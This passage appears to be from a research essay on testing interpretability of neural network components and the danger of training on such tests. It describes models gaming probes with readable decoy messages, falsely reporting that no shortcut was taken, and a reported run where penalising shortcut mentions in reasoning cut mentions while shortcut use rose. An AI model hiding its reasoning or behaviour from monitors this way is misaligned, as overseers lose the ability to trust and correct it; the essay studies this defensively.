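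People's reading time is a more direct measure. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of their sparse circuits but didn't check whether later ones took less time. A fair experiment would have to separate knowledge of the format from general practice. One group could first decode several components from the same network as the test component, while another decoded equally difficult ones from a different network. Any gap between the groups' times on the test component would then come from differences between the two networks.

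Researchers can check the tests on networks whose structure they know. Sharkey and colleagues recommend such "model organisms" for validating interpretability methods. Hand-written programs compiled into weights would be suitable, as would InterpBench's transformers. Researchers could make a second copy of each network in which every possible interface has its own randomly chosen code, with compensating changes that keep the outputs the same. A good test of message format should distinguish this copy from the original, and a good test of internal structure should find the same steps in both.

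### Training on the test

If a test produces a numerical score, a designer can add it to the loss, much as Sheppard and colleagues did with a measure of how easy activations are to compress. But the network can then improve its score without becoming easier to understand.

If training rewards a component when a probe can read its messages, the component could produce a readable copy of each message while the recipient uses a less readable version elsewhere in the activations. The probe would decode every message correctly, but editing the readable copy would have no effect. A reward for short descriptions has the same weakness if the description leaves out part of the activations.

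Researchers can test whether components share a format by changing the readable part of a message and checking that the recipient's answer changes as predicted. They can then change everything else in the message and check that the answer stays the same. These checks are most reliable on values and components that played no part in training. Choosing the best of many training runs by test score is also a mild form of training on the test, so the final check should be one that nobody used to choose the run.

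Whether the reward is for format or content also matters. A reward for format depends only on whether a message follows the common rule, while a reward for content favours some messages over others. Suppose a component has to report whether the network took a shortcut. If training penalises the report "yes", the component can lower the loss by reporting "no" even when the network took one. If training instead penalises inaccurate reports, this false "no" raises the loss.

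Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning. The penalty reduced mentions of shortcuts but not their use. Related terms became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%.

Rewarding a format is safer in this respect, but someone has to know what each message should mean. Bagheri had a label for every packet, so a well-formed packet with the wrong meaning increased the loss. Without labels, a designer can reward components for being consistent with one another, but they could still all be wrong.

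Bagheri's experiments rewarded a format and Google's run penalised content, but the two differ in too many other ways to test whether this distinction matters. Researchers could test it directly by training copies of one model, some with a format reward and others with a content penalty. They would then compare how well each copy's readable messages predicted its behaviour, and whether editing the messages still changed that behaviour. It isn't clear whether anyone has done this.
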